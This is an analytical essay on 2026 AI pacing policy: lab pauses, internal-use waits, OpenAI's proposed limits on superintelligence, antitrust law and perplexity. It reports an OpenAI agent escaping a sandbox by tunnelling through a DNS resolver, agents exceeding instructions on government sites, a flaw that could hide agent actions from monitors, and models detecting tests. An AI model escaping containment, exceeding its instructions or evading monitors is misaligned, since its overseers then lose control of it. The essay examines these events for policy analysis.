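Yedidia finds most of this convincing but doubts that 90 days without incident would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use on its successor. That doubt seems right, because customers mostly ask a model to write, analyse and program, and few of them give it the chance to tamper with a frontier training run. Early release also makes the model available to competing labs. Lifland and Dean mention a "uniform" lag, which would delay outside use as well as internal use and so keep the new model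 from those competitors. Congress could not adopt both the uniform lag and Patel's amendment, so it would have to decide whether it was more worried about secrecy or about new models spreading to competitors.

### The argument over 14 days

Häggström writes that Anthropic's offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, so the policy would give humanity less than three extra months. He compares this with the other choices Amodei has, including giving up the project altogether.

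His figure is a high estimate of the delay, because it assumes no progress during the waits and six model generations, which Häggström suspects is too many. If the old model keeps working at three-quarters of the new one's speed, six waits delay progress by only 21 days. The AI Futures model gives a somewhat longer delay, about four to five weeks to its later milestones. On any of these figures, two weeks per model will not give researchers the time Amodei says they need.

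Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who does not want to slow self-improvement, made a similar criticism. In a June thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a lab which wants a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own staff cannot use it. Otherwise, he said, the frontier advances and the lab gains more power over everyone else. Howard would rather open self-improvement up to as many people as possible, but he thought Anthropic's conduct did not match its words. The 14-day rule meets his demand only for two weeks at a time.

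The best defence of the 14-day wait is that it is practice for a longer one. Lifland, who wants a far slower pace than Amodei, calls the commitment "non-negligible" and sees value in trying out the technique. A lab that has never kept its staff away from its best model does not know how many exceptions they will ask for, or whether its agents will pass work to the restricted model. It is better to find these problems during a two-week trial than after Congress has written a 90-day rule.

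This defence leaves Häggström's moral objection unanswered, because practising for a slowdown falls far short of stopping. The defence also depends on what Anthropic does with the experience. The METR team already working inside the company could check whether staff followed the rule, and Anthropic could publish the exceptions it made. Anthropic could also measure how much faster its research went once it started using the new model. That would replace the invented speeds of three and four with measured ones, and let Congress estimate what a wait of 60 or 90 days would achieve.

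## Training and release pauses the companies imposed on themselves

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts what its staff may do with a model that already exists. Both companies have also temporarily stopped some of their work. OpenAI did so in September, after an agent escaped a sealed test environment, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. Each company describes its pause as a real sacrifice.

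### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It tried to reach a search engine directly and failed, then found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find one another. A program can hide a short message in the address it looks up, and an outside server can reply by the same route. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot.

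OpenAI rated this incident as less serious than the summer's, but it came less than five weeks after the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The paper described new network controls designed so that one compromised service would not by itself give a program access to the internet. In this incident, one poorly filtered service gave a program that access.

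OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In July, OpenAI didn't discover the swarm that attacked Hugging Face until the 20th, twelve days after the test began. One quick detection doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the summer's work on monitoring was worth doing.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. A few hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connected the pause with those cases, but OpenAI's technical report gives the escape of 20 September as the reason. ChatGPT and paid access for software developers continued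 as usual.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement. When the pause became public, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that use of the top models "remains stopped", so part of the halt may have started before the announcement. The halt lasted at most eleven days, counting from the escape. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October.

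Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the meantime, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's own sandboxes and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The agents' work also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security hole, but had not released a new version, which they have now done.

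OpenAI also blocked the DNS route in two places and abandoned the training run that had produced the escape. The agent had escaped even though that run's scoring already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company planned a new run with more alignment training. The penalty's failure is the more troubling part of the episode, because blocking DNS does not stop the next agent from looking for another way out.

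It is hard to judge from outside how much safer OpenAI was on 1 October. The company tested its own defences and decided when they were good enough. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but in late October the two groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

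### What the pause cost OpenAI

Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", a phrase that Constantin quotes beside their case for shared rules. OpenAI's customers could use its products throughout the pause, so the disadvantage must come mainly from its next models arriving later.

The company had been more specific in August, when it wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That work followed a separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Engineers had to check research jobs one at a time before restarting them, and many jobs involving Astra, then an upcoming model, were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI also estimated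 that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored. This extra use continues after a pause ends.

In the September pause, OpenAI also abandoned a training run, and it has not disclosed how much the run cost. The lost days matter less. If METR's trend holds, a rival that kept working would lengthen its models' time horizon by about 4% in six days and 7% in eleven, which is a small disadvantage for a company of OpenAI's size. A pause of several months would be a larger disadvantage, and Altman and Brockman's case for common rules is strongest for pauses of that length.

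### Anthropic's delay, release halt and staff transfers

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing down because of Astra's hacking abilities, while Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

By November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main purposes of the delay are to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

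Amodei says the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred. His statement covers only that decision, and Anthropic had other incidents to learn from. After its models broke out of test environments in the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In the autumn it also announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Still, OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong, while Anthropic paused before starting the run that worried it.

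*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes the other measures. Anthropic has halted the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block requests such as help with a cyberattack. This has delayed some launches. In recent months Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Amodei also says Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, though the total doesn't show how many were serious.

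The delay applies to one pretraining run, and Anthropic's other research and development continues. Staff can still use a model that the company withholds from general release, though for 14 days they may not use it to improve future models.

| | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An agent's escape on 20 September | No incident, according to Amodei |
| What stopped | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
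| What continued | ChatGPT and developer access | Other research and development |
| Length | 6 to 11 days | At least six weeks for pretraining; no fixed end for the release halt |
| Condition for restarting | OpenAI is confident in its added safeguards | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety progress; misuse filters improve |

Each company can restart without anyone else's agreement. "Improve" is an especially loose condition, since a filter that catches slightly more attacks than last month's would meet it. METR's team inside Anthropic could make the condition firmer by reporting how often skilled attackers still get past the filters.

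### Models that staff consider unsafe to release

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees at both companies thought their strongest internal models unsafe to release. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, so the report leaves unclear how widespread the worry is.

Amodei confirmed in his essay that Anthropic was holding back new frontier models from general release because its filters were not yet good enough. This supports the Axios report's account of Anthropic's conduct, but it does not show what the company's employees believe, and it has no bearing on OpenAI.

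How much a release halt helps also depends on why the model is unsafe. If the danger is that criminals would use it, keeping it inside the company removes most of the risk, and better filters may eventually make release acceptable. If the model might act against its developers' wishes, filters on customers' requests would do little, and the company is already exposed because its own staff use the model. Amodei's stated reason for the release halt concerns the first danger. The pretraining delay, with its emphasis on alignment, partly addresses the second.

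### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland adds that the group's simulation probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is much shorter than the six-week delay because research continues in the meantime.

A model that Anthropic had begun to pretrain in November could not have helped with research that month, so during the delay the company's research runs about as fast as it otherwise would have. Research slows later, during the six weeks or so when the new model would have been ready but is not. Researchers then have to use the best older model, so they lose only the difference in how much the two models help.

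The formula for the waiting period gives a rough idea of the size. With the same invented speeds of three and four, the loss is:

**42 days × (1 − 3/4) = 10.5 days**

The AI Futures figure is lower still. A loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42 would mean that the new model made research only about 5 to 8% faster than the model it replaced, though these percentages are only a guide because the simulation is more complicated than this formula. The gap can be this small because Anthropic can keep improving the older model with further training, and the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers learn in December. Some of the computing power set aside for the November run can also go to experiments.

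Any rule that targets pretraining has a known difficulty with advances made outside it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's Pachocki lists such advances among the weaknesses of his own proposal for limits based on perplexity. The post also describes a remarkable recent acceleration in how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict text. If pretraining now brings larger gains than it used to, delaying a run should slow progress more than older trends suggest, which would be one reason to think 2 to 3 days too low. Even a 10-day delay would be tiny beside the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

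The delay also happens only once, while the effects of a 14-day wait for every new model would accumulate. Lifland would go much further than either measure and pause AI research and development itself as soon as possible.

Anthropic's pause also does not bind anyone else. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If a rival reaches a dangerous capability first, a delay at Anthropic does not change when that capability arrives.

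### What Anthropic gives up and what it gains

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. It would use up an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

This is consistent with the AI Futures estimate. Amodei is measuring Anthropic's competitive position, and a product released six weeks late can lose customers to one released on time. Lifland is measuring when AI becomes dangerous. Both can be right, but then a pause is a poor choice if the only aim is to gain time, because the company falls weeks behind its competitors to postpone the danger by days. A cap on research computing power, as Larsen and Dean propose, would slow the research itself.

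The better argument for the pause is that some safety work has to come before training. If thieves copy a model's weights, later security improvements can't recover them. Faults introduced in pretraining may also be harder to correct than to prevent. A company that is not ready in November therefore gains something by waiting until January, even if the timetable hardly changes for the rest of the world.

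OpenAI's September pause shows that a short stop can produce useful security work. Within eleven days the company had found and repaired holes in its sandboxes, and had also discovered a flaw that threatened web software everywhere. But OpenAI had already paused for two weeks in the summer and announced improvements, and an agent still escaped. Pauses of this length seem to be good for finding specific security holes. There is much less reason to expect six weeks to change how well anyone understands a model's goals, or whether it will behave well when it detects no monitoring.

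The staff transfers may matter more than the delay. A hundred people contribute about eleven and a half person-years of work in six weeks, and a hundred person-years if they stay in their new jobs for a year. The AI Futures estimate covers only the pretraining delay, so it leaves out any slowing from taking senior people off capabilities research. RogerDearnaley similarly commented on StanislavKrym's post that the delay is only one of several costly things Anthropic is doing at once.

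How much the transfers slow Anthropic depends on whether the company hires replacements and how much of the transferred researchers' work its models can do. If Claude does most of that work, Anthropic will have gained a larger safety staff without slowing down much. That would help the next model's security but do little to slow frontier AI development.

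## OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

Neither company's pause put an upper limit on how capable its models may eventually become. Altman and Brockman proposed one in their post of 30 November, which rests on two principles:

1. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".
2. Before a lab goes beyond each capability threshold, it should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards.

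Altman and Brockman want to limit the gap between AI and people, hence the words "relative to people." A fixed ceiling on AI would stay the same even if people became better at supervising it. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. According to Constantin, they think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

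Altman and Brockman had raised the idea before. In 2023 they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that people should decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems, as The Decoder reported. They also suggested a cap on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year, and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. In November Altman and Brockman again left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not name an institution that could make the decision.

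### Why alignment might not be enough

OpenAI's core belief is that AI should empower people as much as possible and leave them in charge of their future. The case for a limit starts there:

1. People should remain in control of the future.
2. A system far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned.
3. Alignment alone therefore does not guarantee that people stay in control.
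4. So there should also be a limit on how far AI's abilities exceed people's.

Premise 1 is a value judgement. Someone who cared only about health and wealth might be content to let a benevolent AI run the world, and would not be persuaded by the argument. But most people probably want a say in their own future, and earlier in the year OpenAI had listed human control as a requirement separate from alignment with human intent.

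Premise 2 is less obvious, because people trust better-informed agents all the time. For example, a retired teacher who knows little about bond markets can hand her savings to an honest financial adviser and still control her money. She can read her balance, ask another adviser and move her savings elsewhere. She doesn't need to understand the adviser's methods as long as she can judge the results and act on them.

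Now suppose the adviser runs hundreds of companies on her behalf, in ways no human accountant can follow. Her statements are accurate, but she can't tell what they leave out. Any second opinion comes from another system she understands no better, and reversing one decision might wreck ten others. She no longer controls her money, though she may be richer than ever.

A defender of alignment would answer that a perfectly aligned adviser would not let this happen. Alignment means doing what people intend, and people intend to stay in control. The adviser would explain its plans, leave the big decisions to her and avoid steps she could not undo. If it did anything else, it would not be perfectly aligned, so premise 2 seems to contradict itself.

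This is a serious objection, and explanations alone don't answer it. If the teacher cannot assess a plan, she has to rely on the adviser's summary, and even an honest summary of a thousand-page plan involves choosing what to tell her. The adviser has then in effect made the decision she signs. To leave her a real choice, the adviser would have to propose only plans she can follow, and so hold back much of its intelligence.

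A perfectly aligned AI might therefore impose a limit on itself. If so, people need an outside limit mainly because they cannot tell whether an AI is perfectly aligned. Altman and Brockman's most striking claim is about perfectly aligned AI, but their practical case is stronger if alignment is uncertain.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because people could let an AI become extremely capable but limit what it may do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works on an approach of this kind. It aims to control AI systems' motivations and options well enough that people can use the systems' work to make the next generation safer. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". On this view, people need an AI to behave reliably in the situations it will actually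 face, which is a lower standard than understanding its mind.

Mathematicians could accept the recent AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, without following the AI's reasoning, because a computer program had checked every step. But no program can verify a tax reform or a pandemic plan in this way. Limits on what an AI may do also have to withstand a system that is good at getting around them, and a far weaker system escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in September.

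The argument is therefore persuasive for AI that acts widely in the world but weaker for AI that produces results people can check, and a single limit on general ability would restrict both kinds.

Altman has since put the point more cautiously. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said that things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). That claim is easier to defend than "beyond our control", and it still supports a limit. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had found the conclusion difficult to accept.

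### Monitorability as the first test

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. This follows from their argument, since nobody can control a system without knowing what it is doing. Most other safeguards also depend on monitoring, because a lab can't correct, contain or report behaviour it has not noticed.

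Monitorability also suits a limit relative to people. A lab with good tools might easily monitor a model that a lab without them could not monitor at all. OpenAI's Pachocki wants labs to agree in advance on which monitoring improvements they must make before crossing each threshold, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

The post does not describe a test, but one could work roughly as follows, with invented numbers. Evaluators instruct a model to break a rule secretly in 200 of several thousand tasks, and the lab's monitors try to find those cases. They catch 190 (95%), but only 150 (75%) when a more capable model is tested. If the labs had agreed on a minimum of 90%, the lab could continue with the weaker model but would have to improve its monitoring before going further with the stronger one.

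Even catching 95% of violations might not be enough. If a lab's agents take ten million actions a day and one in 10,000 breaks a rule, the monitors would miss 50 violations a day. Most of those might be trivial, so a sensible test would give more weight to serious violations, such as tampering with the monitors.

Labs often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out what led to a decision. The monitors are increasingly AI models too, so people have to trust one system to report on another. OpenAI caught the September escape quickly but was slow to discover the July swarm.

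It is also easier to see what a model does than to understand why. A lab could log every step an AI took to design a new drug factory and still not know whether the design was safe. A test based on detection would therefore catch an agent that disobeys, but it would do little to help the teacher, whose adviser hides nothing but is too clever for her to follow. Later thresholds would have to test whether people can judge a model's work, and Altman and Brockman have not proposed a way to do that.

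### What would let the limits rise

Altman said in a statement on X that the limits could increase "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Better safety methods are the more straightforward reason. If researchers learned to read a model's intentions directly from its internal workings, people could supervise a more capable model than they can today. The word "confidence" is a weak point, because a lab under commercial pressure may become confident without good evidence. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is therefore important, but someone outside the lab would have to judge the demonstration for it to mean much.

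It is less clear what Altman means by growing human abilities. He may mean better education, better tools or even changes to the human brain. Tools are the most likely source of large gains in the next few years, and the most powerful tools are AI models. An engineer with a good AI assistant can check far more code than one without.

If that counts as growth in human capability, every improvement in AI could help raise the limit on AI, and the limit would then restrain very little. One solution would be to count only what people can do with AI tools that have already passed the previous threshold. Another would be to test people without AI tools, but this would probably set the limit too low, since nobody would supervise a frontier model without them.

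### What the proposal leaves out

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure, but they do not say what value the first limit should have, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They also give no timetable.

Faisal notes that, unlike Amodei, they also do not mention government involvement. OpenAI asked Congress for national requirements in September, so it does not oppose regulation in general. On the podcast, Altman said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, but he did not endorse a particular bill.

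According to Sanders, Altman also said he was not very confident that a lab could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong for people, so there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it goes. By including speed, he moves closer to Amodei's speed limit. Altman considers such limits more important than Dwarkesh Patel's proposal to let the public use a model before it helps to automate research.

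In a short commentary, Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, called OpenAI's post a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Downes is nearly right about the present text, since no lab could break a limit that nobody has set. But he goes too far if he means that a limit that can rise is no limit at all. A bank may lend more as its capital grows, but the rule still limits how much it can lend on the capital it has. The second principle could work the same way if a lab that failed to prove its safeguards had to stop. Whether it does depends on details that Altman and Brockman left out.

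Landymore complains that Altman runs one of the biggest AI labs and could do something about the pace himself. Altman and Brockman answer that more cautious labs fall behind without shared rules, and they cite the ground OpenAI lost to competitors by pausing in September. That is a good reason not to stop alone for long, but not a good reason to leave a number out of the proposal, because OpenAI could publish the level at which it thinks all labs should stop and keep working at the same pace.

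### May competitors agree to hold back?

Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. American antitrust law is based on much the same belief, so it is awkward to ask competitors to agree on a limit to how good their products may become.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might also treat a coordinated pause in AI development as illegal *per se*.

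A ceiling on capability is a little different from a pause. Labs could keep selling and improving their models until they reached the ceiling, and could sell as many copies as they liked afterwards. But they would still be agreeing not to offer customers something better. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. The carmakers allegedly delayed something that would have protected the public, whereas the labs would say they were delaying a danger.

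A court might not accept that distinction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

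The risk depends heavily on how the labs cooperate. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that resembles OpenAI's second principle. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a lab whose model fails the test stops work on it. Other labs receive a warning and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could take several forms:

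| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement | Cautious labs fall behind |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger a pause | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still holds back its rivals' products | Could work if the auditor has enough access |
| The labs sign a pact with one another | High; a court might refuse to consider safety at all | Could work with inspections and penalties |
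| A law requires every lab to stop at a threshold | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Binds all labs under that law |

Inspections, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pact between the labs more likely to hold, but they would also give a court clear evidence that the pact exists.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their main evidence is the public exchange of 12 September, when the heads of the other companies responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. They also cite the staff letter of July. The plaintiffs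 do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that a joint slowdown gives subscribers less for their money.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct by competitors is not enough, and several executives praising one essay could easily fall short. If the labs accepted Altman and Brockman's proposal and signed common limits, later plaintiffs would not have this problem.

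Damages could be large, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement had cost 20 million subscribers $2 each a month for a year, the loss would be $480 million and the award would be $1.44 billion. A company's lawyers might advise against signing even if they expected to win in court.

The legal risk also depends on how the executives frame their requests. Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Amodei's appeal to Congress has that protection, while an appeal to rivals has less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has acted against companies merely for inviting a competitor to collude. In 2006 the marketing company Valassis settled such a case after its chief executive used a public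 call with investors to propose ending a price war. An open proposal about safety is much easier to defend, but Altman's later call for governments to set the limit carries even less legal risk.

### What officials say and what they could change

Federal officials have given the labs little encouragement. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Three days after Amodei's September essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for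 AI antitrust exemptions* (2026).

By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration viewed this as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and favour structured safety talks in the meantime.

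Amodei had asked for less in September, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them.

The mildest option is guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a safety agreement by the rule of reason. The labs could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), Felstead had already argued that policymakers have the tools to ease the labs' fear of liability.

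Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. AI labs could similarly choose a safety test that is easier for their own models to pass than for a newcomer's.

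However, a serious weakness of guidance is that it tells companies what federal agencies intend to do but does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The September lawsuit could have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had approved of everything the executives said.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials would have to find that the agreement addressed a threat to national defence and that a less restrictive arrangement would not be enough. An administration that dismisses the labs' request as an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to make those findings.

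Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. The labs would then be following the law and would not need a pact. Congress would also have to set a numerical limit and a penalty, both of which Altman and Brockman left out, because courts and agencies could not enforce the requirement without them.

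## Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure for such limits eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he argued that labs should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also released OpenAI's scores. OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), which also quotes Pachocki telling MIT Technology Review in December, "We must establish a stopping point."

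### How to calculate perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a model, researchers take a text that was not in its training data and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

Suppose the text is a line of computer code, `return total / count`. The model has read "return" and has to predict the other three tokens. (The probabilities are invented.)

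| Next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| / | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| count | 0.8 | 0.223 |

Log-perplexity is the average of the last column, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

**log-perplexity = (0.693 + 2.303 + 0.223) ÷ 3 = 1.073**

**perplexity = e^1.073 = 2.92**

On average, this model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss.

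The loss can also be turned back into a probability. Here e^−1.073 is 0.34, the geometric mean of the three probabilities and a fair summary of the probability the model typically gave the right token. The ordinary average is 0.47. The geometric mean is lower because the logarithm heavily penalises the 10% chance the model gave the division sign.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code, which it keeps out of their training data, and has used code for this test since GPT-3.5. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says that OpenAI's chart reports log-perplexity with the natural logarithm, as in the example above. The probabilities in this table are calculated on that basis.

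| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Current models | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | New mathematical results begin | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects | About 50% |

Cornelißen (2026) adds in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Pachocki links the level of GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, with fluent conversation.

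One reason a rise from 40% to 47% could separate GPT-4 from a model that solves open problems in mathematics is that most tokens are easy. In code, a model can guess most brackets and repeated variable names, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the few tokens that require it to understand the program. Suppose that 70% of tokens are easy and the model gives each of them 95%. If the whole improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 came from the other 30%, the typical probability on those hard tokens would rise from about 5% to 9%, a much larger relative gain.

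Small gains per token also multiply over a long text. For a program of 1,000 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.15 per token makes the model e^150 (about 10^65) times as likely to produce that exact program.

None of this explains why mathematical discoveries should begin at 0.76. Pachocki found that level by looking back at what OpenAI's models could do. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess by someone who has seen OpenAI's unreleased models, and other labs cannot derive it themselves.

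### Why OpenAI likes the measure

Pachocki thinks most techniques in modern AI only use intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compressing a text and predicting it are equivalent, because a good predictor can give short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. At GPT-4's score, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would shrink to about 164 kilobytes, and at a score of 0.76, to about 137. To save those extra kilobytes, a model has to learn subtler patterns, such as what a function is for or which error a programmer is guarding against.

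If he is right, the loss tracks the source of a model's abilities, while an ordinary test samples a few of the results. A lab can also calculate the loss as soon as pretraining ends, or on a saved copy partway through, months before there is a product to test. And the loss falls gradually, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

A limit on loss would also catch the efficiency gains that a cap on research computing power misses, because the limit applies to the resulting model. In a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes.

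Perplexity may also be harder for a model to fake than a test of behaviour. In November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake. METR published a summary in its *Notes*. A freshly pretrained model that is only predicting the next token of a file has much less opportunity to fake its result, though nobody has proved that this is impossible.

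### Pachocki's own caveats

Pachocki acknowledges that scores differ from one dataset to another. Code is more regular than most prose, so a model that scores 0.8 on OpenAI's code would probably do much worse on novels. Labs have also been training their models on more code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this has distorted OpenAI's chart, since part of the improvement might come from the additional code rather than greater general ability. OpenAI also says that its test set is small.

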